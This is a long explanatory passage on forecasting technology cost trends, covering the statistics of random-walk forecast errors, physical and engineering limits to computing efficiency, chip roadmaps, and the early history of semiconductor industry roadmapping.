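In a random walk, a shock changes cost permanently, and the usual decline resumes from the new level. The forecast therefore starts at the latest observed cost and continues at the average past rate. Fitting a line through the data instead treats departures from it as noise, so cost is expected to return to the line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random-walk forecast was more accurate on average than extending a fitted line, especially at short horizons.

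If the shocks in different years are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

s²(h + h²/m)

where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The term h comes from future shocks. Each adds s² to the variance, so h of them add s²h. Even someone who knew the true drift exactly would face this error.

The term h²/m comes from not knowing the true drift. The forecaster estimates it by averaging m yearly changes, and that average has a variance of s²/m. An error in the yearly rate repeats every year, so after h years the total error is h times as large and its variance is h² times as large. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the drift is the larger source of error. The forecaster also has to estimate s, which multiplies the expected squared error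 by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This doubles it when m = 5 but adds only 12% when m = 20.

In real data, good years tend to follow good years, so the shocks are not quite independent. Part of this pattern is an artefact of averaging prices over each year, which creates it even in a pure random walk. Farmer and Lafond allowed each year's change to include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, so one shock moves cost by a total of 1 + θ times its original size. With long horizons and plenty of data, this multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²), in the simplified form given by Lafond and colleagues.

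### How well the formula matched real errors

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Each forecast used only five past yearly changes, which let them make as many forecasts as possible from short series. A one-year forecast error that is ordinary for transistors would be extreme for milk, so they divided each error by that technology's recent volatility before pooling the results.

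The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted without the correction for correlated shocks. With that correction (θ = 0.63), which nearly doubles the variance, the predictions matched at almost every horizon, though they were slightly too small at one and two years. The spread of errors around the average also matched. Longer histories reduced the errors about as much as expected if each technology's drift stayed constant.

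The match is limited evidence for the model because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit these same errors. When they estimated θ from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, and they rejected this value in tests as too low to explain the errors. The higher value may therefore be compensating for something missing from the model, such as occasional changes in drift. Still, it worked across all 20 horizons, which was not guaranteed, and it gives forecasters more realistic error bands than the lower value.

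The forecasts also became slightly too optimistic at long horizons, with costs falling more slowly than predicted. There was some evidence of this bias beyond 11 years, but up to that point it was too small to distinguish from chance. Alberth's *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, a separate test of Wright's law, found a different source of optimism. Its forecasts had little bias on a logarithmic scale but overestimated the cost reductions in money. For example, if a forecast of $100 is equally likely to be half or double the true cost, the errors balance on a logarithmic scale, but the true cost averages $125.

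In 2013, solar panels cost $0.82 per watt, and Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by roughly 10% a year, to about $0.30 in 2023 (in 2013 dollars). Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, which is slightly less in 2013 dollars. This is well inside the predicted range, but it tests the forecast for only one technology over ten years.

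Lafond and colleagues did the same for Wright's law, using 51 technologies. Their error formula is

s²(h + F²/P)

where s is now the volatility left after Wright's law has explained what it can. F is the total future growth in the logarithm of cumulative production, and P is the sum of the squares of its past yearly growth. If cumulative production keeps growing at a constant rate, F²/P becomes h²/m and the formula is the same as before. This is Sahal's equivalence again, now with random shocks included.

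The formula also shows the risk of applying Wright's law to a production boom. If future production grows twice as fast as in the past, F doubles and the second term quadruples. A forecaster can apply Wright's law to any production plan, but the forecast becomes less certain as the plan departs from past experience.

In the hindcasts, the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was slightly better overall, though it was again given the true production figures. Lafond and colleagues recommend the generalised Moore's law for forecasts that assume business as usual. They consider Wright's law more useful for judging a policy that would change production, provided that production drives costs. They stress that nobody has established that it does.

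### A worked example for computing

Suppose the cost of a computation has halved every two years, the volatility s is 0.2 in natural logarithms, and the forecaster has data on 20 past yearly changes. The value of s is only illustrative.

After 10 years, the central forecast is a 32-fold gain. The standard deviation of the error is 0.2 × √(10 + 100/20) = 0.775, or a factor of about 2.2 either way (e^0.775). After 30 years, the central forecast is a gain of about 33,000-fold, and the standard deviation is 0.2 × √(30 + 900/20) = 1.732, or a factor of about 5.7. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation of the forecast. The last column adds the correction for correlated shocks.

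| Years ahead | Central forecast | Band with independent shocks | Band with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32-fold | 15- to 69-fold | 11- to 90-fold |
| 20 | 1,024-fold | 290- to 3,600-fold | 185- to 5,700-fold |
| 30 | about 33,000-fold | 5,800- to 185,000-fold | 3,100- to 345,000-fold |

A band from 3,100 to 345,000 is wide, but it corresponds to average doubling times between 1.6 and 2.6 years. Whether such a forecast is good enough depends on whether the user needs the rate or the final amount.

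Longer records would help only up to a point. With 50 past changes instead of 20, the 30-year factor for independent shocks would fall from 5.7 to 4.0. With unlimited data it would still be 3.0, because future shocks would remain.

A volatility of 0.2 is also rather low for computing. Farmer and Lafond estimated 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for memory chips. The 30-year factor rises from 5.7 to 8 with the transistor figure, and to 27 with the memory figure. Across their whole sample, technologies that improved faster were more volatile. The line they fitted gives a volatility of about 0.28 for a technology whose cost halves every two years.

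### Costs that stop falling

A random walk with drift has no lower limit, so the model allows costs to keep falling by the same percentage forever. The error band accounts for random variation around the trend, but not for the possibility that some limit ends the trend.

Baumgärtner and Farmer show how a technology's total cost can approach a floor when only some of its parts get cheaper. Since 1980, wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have stayed roughly flat on average for almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, these flat costs make up a growing share of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of onshore wind power to fall more slowly, reaching about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually levelling off near $35. For solar power, the costs of panels and everything else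 have both fallen by about 12% a year, so they expect the total to keep falling, to about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050.

A forecaster who looked only at the total cost of wind power could easily miss this. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $90 halves every two years and $10 never changes. The total falls by 45% in the first two years, but by only 18% between the eighth year and the tenth. That slowdown would be hard to predict from the early data. Computers also have costs that act like the fixed $10. Even a free processor would have made the $809 Dell of 2005 only 27% cheaper.

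Looking at the parts separately answers the objection well, but it still requires extrapolation, now for each part. The $35 floor is based on the assumption that installation costs will stay flat because they have been flat so far. Better installation methods could lower the floor.

### When the trend itself changes

The formula also assumes that a technology's drift never changes permanently. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in trend in their data, but reply that the hindcasts include those breaks, so the measured errors already reflect them, and that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is a fair reply for a typical technology over ten or twenty years, but a weaker one for a particular technology, because an error band that is right on average can be far too narrow for a technology whose trend breaks.

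In Nordhaus's record, computing progress sped up in the mid-1980s, and by 2005 the gain was more than 9,000 times what the previous decade's trend implied. With a volatility of s = 0.2, ten past changes and θ = 0.63, one standard deviation at 20 years is a factor of 8, so the actual gain was more than four standard deviations above the forecast. It would have been within two standard deviations only if the volatility had been about 0.44, higher than for any of the hardware series in Farmer and Lafond's data. The comparison is rough, because Nordhaus fitted the slopes to scattered machines rather than to a yearly cost series, but it suggests that computing's drift has changed by more than the formula allows for. A slowdown would be just as hard to foresee as that speed-up was.

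Nagy and colleagues cited evidence that information technology had improved faster than exponentially over long periods. They therefore suggested that the generalised Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over short periods, and that Wright's law might be much more accurate over long ones.

A slowdown in production could cause a break. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. When it does, the two laws' forecasts will differ. For solar power in 2050, the generalised Moore's law gives the $8 mentioned above, while Wright's law gives a median of $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios for the energy transition. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, so even this case may not show which law is right.

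Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*. They looked for breaks in the percentage by which costs fall with each doubling of production, and in the percentage by which they fall each year. Doublings take longer as a technology matures, so if Wright's law held exactly, the reduction per doubling would stay the same and the yearly reduction would shrink. If the generalised Moore's law held exactly, the yearly reduction would stay the same and the reduction per doubling would grow.

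When technologies moved from accelerating to steady growth in production, the cost reduction per doubling of cumulative production rose in 10 of 17 cases, while the yearly cost reduction did not rise in 13 of 19. If this pattern is general, slower growth in production does slow the fall in costs, but by less than Wright's law implies. There are too few cases to establish this, and most of them are national. In the only two global cases, costs fell faster per year in the later phase.

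Forecasts that use an S-curve instead of an exponential are still uncertain, because the forecaster has to estimate where the curve will level off. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, fitted S-curves to the spread of technologies and tested how accurate such forecasts are. Their 90% interval for the electricity that solar panels will supply in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold range. Long forecasts based on Wright's law have this kind of uncertainty too, because they depend on a forecast of production. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating S-curves as causes or laws, and argues that careless use can turn politically contested processes into "stories of inevitability".

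### Technologies missing from the tests

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear power, whose cost in the series rose by about 14% a year. The choice made sense because they were studying only improving technologies. But they judged improvement from the complete series, which a forecaster in the past could not have seen. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse might be dropped, which would exclude some of the worst forecasts from the results.

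Even a large, well-funded industry with decades of experience can fail to get cheaper. *The structure of technological learning (2026)* notes that nuclear reactors have at times shown "negative learning", with costs rising as the world built more of them.

The remaining sample is not representative either. Researchers collected whatever series they could find, often from earlier studies of falling costs, and Lafond and colleagues warn that this probably creates a strong bias. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. Only four are electronic hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the oil shock of 1973 raised the price of the industry's main raw material.

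Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on particular technologies by repeating the analysis 10,000 times, each time with a random half of the sample removed. The growth of forecast errors kept the same shape, which rules out a few unusual series as the cause of the result. The test cannot correct for technologies missing from the original sample, since every random half was drawn from it.

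They also argue that better data would probably make the forecasts more accurate. Many series leave out improvements in quality, such as the difference between an early television and a late one, which adds noise. That is plausible for ordinary errors, but better measurement of the technologies in the sample would not show how often technologies outside it stalled.

Most of this evidence also comes from one circle of researchers. Farmer is an author of the 2013 hindcasts, both error formulas, the wind and solar forecasts and the S-curve study, and much of the work uses the same database. Alberth's test, a partial exception, also found that Wright's law forecasts well. But according to Lafond and colleagues, it found Wright's law vastly better than a time trend, whereas they found the two almost tied.

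### How little evidence reaches thirty years

Farmer and Lafond stopped their main test at 20 years because few of their series were longer. They report that including every possible horizon, up to 73 years, did not change the results significantly. This adds little evidence about computing, because few of the series are long enough to test distant forecasts. A 30-year forecast based on five past changes needs at least 36 years of data, and only five of the 53 technologies have that much: transistors, memory chips, aluminium, magnesium and American milk.

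Together they allow 59 forecasts at exactly 30 years, of which 44 are for milk, three are for transistors and two are for memory chips. The five transistor and memory chip forecasts cover almost the same 30 years, so they amount to little more than one trial for each technology. The 30-year band in the worked example therefore extrapolates the error formula as well as the trend.

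## Physical limits and engineering roadmaps

Computing can double every two years for 30 years only if 15 more doublings are possible. Past data can't show whether they are, but physics offers some independent evidence. The most fundamental limits are too distant to constrain a 30-year forecast much, but the limits of ordinary silicon chips are close enough to matter.

### The most a kilogram of matter could compute

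In 2000, the physicist Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if only the laws of physics held it back. Each step of a computation moves a system from one distinguishable state to another. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, and the minimum gets shorter as the system's energy rises. A computer with energy E can perform at most

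2E ÷ πħ

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly. If all the energy in a kilogram of matter (E = mc²) went into computing, the limit would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Memory has its own limit, which depends on how many different states the matter can take. For a kilogram in a one-litre volume, Lloyd put it at about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

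Nobody expects to build this machine, because its memory would be a plasma at more than 500 million degrees and correcting its errors could take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd also considered ordinary matter with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. The computers of 2000 were some 40 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the ultimate limit. Lloyd calculated that Moore's law would take 250 years to close that gap, and thought it highly unlikely the trend would last that long. By the same arithmetic, reaching the limit for ordinary matter would take about 200 years.

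### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

A much nearer limit concerns heat. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. As MeteoWeb's *Il limite termodinamico del calcolo* (2026) explains, a bit can be in either of two states before erasure and in only one afterwards. Its entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are possible, therefore falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which they do as heat.

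The derivation doesn't depend on transistors, so the limit holds for any technology that erases bits. But a computer doesn't have to erase bits. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it loses no information and has no minimum energy requirement. AND loses information, because three pairs of inputs all give 0. Lloyd recounts that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to do any computation using only reversible steps, which lose no information. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy, but nearly all commercial chips use irreversible logic.

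Cooling a computer lowers Landauer's limit, but the refrigerator also uses energy. Physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimated in 2026 that a superconducting memory bit at 4.2 kelvin could work at about five times Landauer's limit for that temperature. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, the figure is based partly on simulations, and one of the paper's three reviewers opposed the final version. Even if the estimate is right, a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature. With that work included, the total is about five times the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators need considerably more work.

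### How much efficiency is left in silicon

Ordinary chips need far more energy than Landauer's minimum, partly to avoid errors. Random thermal motion can push a bit over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier were only Landauer's minimum, kT ln 2, that probability would be one half, and the memory would be useless. A chip with 100 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, has 10²⁰ chances of an error every second. Limiting errors to about one a second requires a barrier of 46 kT, which is 66 times Landauer's minimum.

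A chip also uses energy to charge its wires when it sends signals, and in ordinary designs nearly all of that energy turns into heat. Shrinking has helped transistors more than wires, because the energy needed to charge a given length of wire hardly depends on how thin the wire is.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, combined these two costs to estimate how efficient silicon processors could become:

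energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

The first term is the energy for switching transistors and the second is the energy for charging wires. Ho and colleagues assumed one wire for each transistor that switches, so N appears in both terms. They considered operations on 4-bit numbers, the smallest that seem useful for AI, and used a range of values for each input.

| Input | Low end | High end | Where the range comes from |
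|---|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's minimum plus a margin against errors |
| N, switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | A bare multiplier, up to one with heavy overhead |
| C, capacitance of a metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | A tenfold improvement, down to none |
| L, wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | The smallest plausible transistors, up to those in a roadmap for 2037 |
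| V, voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | Near the practical minimum, up to the same roadmap's figure |

They then drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the energy for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They rated Nvidia's H100 at 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To compare the two, they assumed that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, which puts the limit for 16-bit operations at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

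The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the headroom could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The ranges are also matters of judgement. The limit applies only to the current kind of chip and could be passed by technologies the estimate excludes, such as analogue, optical and reversible computing, carbon nanotubes, and chips that calculate inside their memory.

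The remaining room for efficiency gains depends partly on the voltage that chip makers choose. Chips now run at roughly 0.7 volts. Studies cited by Ho and colleagues found that some circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because leakage wastes more energy below that. If the other inputs stay at the middle of their ranges, an operation at 0.6 volts takes about 3.6 times as much energy as one at 0.24 volts. But low-voltage chips run slowly, so a customer would need more of them. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. At those prices, most buyers would rather have a fast chip than an efficient one. Chip makers may therefore stop well short of the physical limit unless electricity becomes a larger share of the total cost.

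Later works disagree about the estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adopts it unchanged. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor for ordinary silicon at around 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). It cites Ho and colleagues, but their central estimate works out at only 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation. The H100 uses about 700, so a floor of 100 would leave only a sevenfold gain, about two standard deviations below their central estimate of the gain. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) is also less optimistic about conventional chips, assigning the range from 1 to 100 femtojoules to devices that go beyond digital silicon. No experiment has settled these competing judgements about what engineers can achieve.

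The limit on price-performance is further away, because chips cost so much more than the electricity they use. At 2023 prices, free chips would cut the total cost of computing 11-fold. Combined with the 207-fold gain in efficiency, the reduction would be about 2,300-fold. *GATE* also assumes that electricity will become ten times cheaper. It caps operations per dollar at 100,000 times the starting value and warns that other bottlenecks may come first. Free chips are an extreme assumption, so both figures are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

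### From headroom to years

Headroom converts into time through a simple formula:

years left = doubling time × log₂(headroom)

A 200-fold headroom contains log₂(200) = 7.6 doublings, and a 1,000-fold headroom contains 10.

| Headroom | Doublings | Years if doubling takes 2 years | Years if doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-fold | 7.6 | 15 | 23 |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 20 | 30 |

If the headroom were five times as large, it would allow only 2.3 more doublings, or five to seven more years of growth, so large errors in estimating it matter less than one might expect. The doubling time matters at least as much, and it depends on what one measures. Rahman's figure of 40% annual growth for leading AI chips means a doubling about every two years, whereas Ho and colleagues cite 2.7 years for graphics chips doing 32-bit arithmetic.

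In the 200-fold case, efficiency would reach the ceiling in 2037, 15 years after the H100 came out. The formula assumes that growth continues at full speed until then, so 2037 is not a prediction of when progress will stop. Under a logistic curve with the same starting point and ceiling, efficiency would reach only half the ceiling after 15 years and 90% after about 22. Progress could also stop earlier because the next improvement cost too much, or continue past the ceiling because a new kind of device replaced the old one. The calculation is most useful for checking long forecasts. Fifteen more doublings in energy efficiency, for example, would be about twice as many as the central estimate leaves for silicon.

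### The plan to 2038

Chip makers plan several generations ahead. Imec, a research institute in Belgium that develops manufacturing methods with the major chip companies, published a new roadmap in May 2026. It runs from the current "2-nanometre" generation, N2, through generations named in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre. These names are marketing labels. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) points to two more meaningful numbers, the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates and the height of a standard cell (the small block of transistors from which designers build a logic gate). Multiplying them gives a rough measure of a logic gate's area.

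The dimensions below come from Always Be Curious and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). The last column is calculated from those dimensions.

| Generation | Expected | Gate spacing | Cell height | Area compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 100% |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 82% |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 42% |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 31% |

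If everything goes to plan, logic cells will be about 3.25 times as dense in 2038 as in 2026, which is a doubling about every seven years. Most of the gain comes from shorter cells. Gate spacing contributes little, and it doesn't shrink at all between the A10 node, due around 2030, and the A5 node.

Cells can become that short because designers plan to stack transistors. Logic circuits use n-type and p-type transistors, which now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) places one on top of the other. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, published in September 2026, identifies A7, the generation after A10, as the most likely starting point for CFETs. Always Be Curious dates A7 to the early 2030s.

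CFETs are hard to manufacture. One method builds both transistors in a single sequence, which requires etching and filling very deep, narrow structures. Another makes them separately but requires flipping the wafer twice, which distorts it and makes the connections hard to align. With a new way of contacting the lower transistors from behind, imec raised the share that survived from 45% to 85%. That is good progress for a laboratory, but a commercial chip needs billions of working transistors. TrendForce reports that the chip maker TSMC has demonstrated a CFET test circuit with about 1,000.

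Printing such small features also requires finer lithography. Today's machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can resolve details of about 13 nanometres. A newer type collects light over a wider angle and resolves 8 nanometres. A third type, with a still wider angle, may be necessary for A3. The spacing between wires would fall from 22 nanometres to between 12 and 16, which is about where wire shrinking ended in an earlier imec roadmap, according to eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling*.

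A roadmap is a coordinated plan, and its dates tend to slip. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* reported an earlier version in which CFETs would arrive in 2028. In *CMOS goes 3D*, van Gerven (2024) described a version that put A2, the generation after A3, in 2036. The 2026 version puts A2 at about 2041, five years later. The wider industry's international roadmap had a similar problem in the 2010s. In The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*, the supercomputing expert Marc Snir says it had been too optimistic for a decade, with innovations arriving late or not at all. A density doubling every seven years is therefore closer to an optimistic case than to a cautious one.

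### Shrinking, stacking and spreading out

Chip makers can still raise the number of transistors in a product much faster than the density of logic cells, by stacking more layers in the same area or placing more silicon side by side. If the number of transistors in a package keeps doubling every two years until 2038, it will rise 64-fold. Denser cells would supply a factor of only 3.25, so the remaining factor of about 20 would have to come from more silicon. Total transistor counts could therefore keep following Moore's law while cost and heat moved further away from it.

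While Dennard scaling held, shrinking transistors limited the growth of chips' power use and heat. Smaller transistors still take less energy to switch, but the savings are modest. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) concludes that scaling has nearly stopped bringing cost and energy advantages, because each unit of chip area costs more to make and the energy needed to hold information on a chip is falling more slowly.

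Stacking saves area but adds manufacturing steps, so it can raise or lower the cost per transistor. Always Be Curious reports that Intel's CFET experiments shrank logic circuits by 30% to 50%. With a 30% shrink, each transistor gets cheaper only if the cost of processing a wafer rises by less than 43%, while with a 50% shrink that cost could rise by almost 100%. Stacking has worked well in flash memory. According to SemiAnalysis, the manufacturer SK Hynix got 44% more memory from each wafer when it went from 238 layers to 321. But flash is better suited to stacking than logic is, because manufacturers can etch through many of its identical layers at once, and most of its cells are idle at any moment, so they produce little heat.

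Stacked logic circuits are busy much of the time, and heat from the lower layers has to escape through the upper ones or out through the back. An H100 already gives off up to 700 watts from about eight square centimetres. Two such layers in the same area would double the heat per square centimetre unless designers slowed them down or made them more efficient. imec lists getting power into chips and heat out of them among the obstacles to further scaling. Supplying power from the back of the wafer partly helps, because the current no longer has to pass through 15 or more layers of wiring. Less power is then lost as heat, and the front has more room for signals.

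Building outwards avoids this concentration of heat, because each square centimetre has to shed only its own heat. The total heat and the cost of the silicon still grow with the area. The lithography machine also limits the size of a single chip, because it can expose only about 800 square millimetres at a time. The H100, at 814, is about as large as a chip can get. This limit follows from the design of the machine's lenses and masks, although Jacobs calls it a physical law in *The microchip era may be ending*. The optics in newer machines shrink the pattern by an extra factor of two in one direction, so a mask of the same size covers only about 400 square millimetres.

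Companies get around the size limit by joining several smaller chips, called chiplets, in one package. This can reduce costs because a defect spoils a smaller piece of silicon. If defects fall at random, averaging one per ten square centimetres, about 45% of eight-square-centimetre chips will have none, compared with 82% of two-square-centimetre chips. A company can gain this advantage only once, and it has to pay for the packaging. Sending data between chips also takes more energy. Ho and colleagues give about 0.6 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules) for sending a bit across a chip and 1 to 10 for sending it to another chip.

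Cerebras, a chip company in California, uses a whole silicon wafer as one processor with four trillion transistors. Nvidia's largest processor had 208 billion when Jacobs compared them. The wafer-sized processor avoids much of the slow traffic between chips, but its transistors aren't smaller or inherently cheaper than those in a smaller chip made with the same process.

### The memory bottleneck

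Processors spend much of their energy fetching data. By Ho and colleagues' figures, reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 16-bit number takes about 80. A 16-bit calculation takes about 0.15 picojoules, so fetching a number uses as much energy as roughly 500 calculations with it.

The energy a program spends moving data depends on how often it reuses each number. Multiplying two large matrices reuses every entry thousands of times, so each fetch serves many operations. A language model writing for a single user reads nearly all its active parameters for each new word or word fragment, and does only about two operations with each parameter. Serving many users at once helps because the model can use each parameter it reads for all of them. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) identifies the wiring within and between chips as the main source of wasted energy in AI hardware, so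 better arithmetic circuits alone can't bring the full gain. If data movement takes half the energy and doesn't improve, a 200-fold improvement in everything else will only halve the total. Ho and colleagues assume that the short wires inside an arithmetic unit are typical of the whole processor, which makes their estimate generous.

Stacking and packaging may help more here than anywhere else, because they shorten the distance data must travel. AI processors and their memory now sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries signals between them. Imec plans to build memory into the interposer itself. According to Always Be Curious, the bandwidth of that memory would rise 200-fold between A14 and A2, from 0.01 to 2 terabytes per second per square millimetre. It would double about every 1.7 years, much faster than the planned growth in logic density. But this memory is a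 cache, a small store for frequently used data. Its density would grow only 7.5-fold over the whole roadmap, so large AI models would still have to keep most of their data elsewhere.

### Gains without smaller transistors

Better software can make programs run much faster on existing hardware. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson and colleagues timed the multiplication of two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. A simple program in Python, a convenient but slow language, took about seven hours on a computer with 18 cores. Rewriting it in C, a language closer to the hardware, made it 47 times as fast. They then divided the work among the cores, kept data close to the processor, and used instructions that handle several numbers at once. The final version took 0.41 seconds, making it more than 60,000 times as fast as the first. If hardware speed doubled every two years,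 the same gain would take about 32 years.

The programmers could not repeat a speedup this large, because even perfect code would have been only 2.5 times faster than their final version. The task takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, so the final version performed about 335 billion a second, or 40% of the computer's maximum. Much of the world's software is closer in efficiency to the first version than to the last, so many programs could be sped up this way, but each only once. The heaviest users of computing already have most of these gains, because AI companies and scientists generally rely on matrix routines that specialists have tuned for years.

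Unlike faster hardware, new algorithms speed up computing by reducing the number of operations. Nobody knows in advance how many improvements remain for a given problem, so these gains can recur. The gains on any one problem are limited, since a program must at least read its input, but people keep finding new problems.

Specialised chips save energy by leaving out circuitry their task doesn't need. Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100 suggest how much there is to save. The chip has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can perform per clock cycle. They guess that at least a third of its circuitry serves such operations, or about 49,000 transistors each. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Removing all the overhead would therefore gain a factor of ten, or a little over three doublings, but some of the overhead is necessary to control the chip. A specialised chip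 may also suit future programs badly. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that tensor processors, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, lose some of their energy advantage when the work departs from the patterns their designers assumed.

More radical designs might start a new series of gains. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues that digital chips waste much of what their materials could do, and proposes chips that compute directly with physical processes that ordinary designs suppress. The silicon limit that Ho and colleagues calculated would not apply to such chips, but they would have to replace hardware and software that the industry has refined for decades.

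### Remote limits and slowing trends

*How far can we push computing?* (MIT Technology Review, October 2026) compares computing's recent slowdown with its physical limits. According to a summary of the article, *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), five trends have slowed or ended: transistor density, power use (Dennard scaling), computation per joule, magnetic storage density and optical fibre capacity. The article stresses that these trends are observations about engineered systems and that the physical limits lie far beyond any existing machine. The gap is about 35 orders of magnitude for speed but under six for energy, which makes Landauer's limit on energy use by far the nearest.

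Both halves of the argument are right, but the first matters more for forecasting the next few decades. A distant limit removes one reason to expect progress to stop, but it doesn't determine how fast progress will be on the way. All five trends slowed while the ultimate limits were still remote. Lloyd wrote in 2000 that two more decades of exponential improvement would bring computers down to the scale of single atoms, and nothing in physics ruled that out. The H100 appeared 22 years later with one transistor per 10,000 square nanometres, enough area for a single layer of about 70,000 silicon atoms.

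Some engineers think the slowdown is exaggerated. Suman Datta of Georgia Tech calls the idea that density scaling has stopped "a false narrative" and argues that the technology has become so advanced that only a few places can develop it further. The imec roadmap supports his claim that scaling has not stopped, but it shows density rising at less than a third of the old pace, and only if stacked transistors work at scale.

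Returning to the old pace for decades would probably require a successor to today's silicon logic. Candidates include reversible circuits and optical connections. CMOS took about 20 years to go from invention to dominance, so a technology that could sustain the trend in the 2040s probably already exists in a laboratory. Someone will have to pay for its development long before it can compete with silicon.

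## How chip makers kept the pace and what it cost them

Each new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software, and dozens of companies have to start developing them years before anyone can sell the chips. From the late 1980s, American chip makers coordinated this work through shared roadmaps. They assumed that past trends would continue and worked out what suppliers would have to deliver, and when, to make that happen. The industry may therefore have made Moore's law true by planning for it, which would make the pace a matter of choice.

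### Who wrote the roadmaps, and what they asked for

The planning began in 1987 with workshops for SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers and the federal government. *International Technology Roadmaps*, by Spencer and Seidel, is an insiders' account from about 1995. In 1991, a federal advisory committee brought together nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government to consider whether the country could have a 0.12-micrometre manufacturing process by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. They drew up a plan for doing it. Spencer and Seidel recall that people in the industry generally felt the technology could move faster, though there was some doubt about whether it would be worth the money. People close to the technology evidently thought they had some choice about its pace.

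The Semiconductor Industry Association then took over the planning and put Moore, at that time Intel's chairman, in charge. In November 1992, about 200 people met in Irving, Texas, to write a 15-year roadmap. They started from a table of targets that extended historical trends. Eleven working groups, each covering an area such as lithography or packaging, worked out what it would take to meet them. These are some of the targets:

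| Target | 1992 | 1998 | 2001 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Bits on a memory chip | 16 million | 256 million | 1 billion | 16 billion |
| Area of a logic chip (mm²) | 250 | 600 | 800 | 1,250 |
| Processing cost per cm² | $4.00 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.50 |

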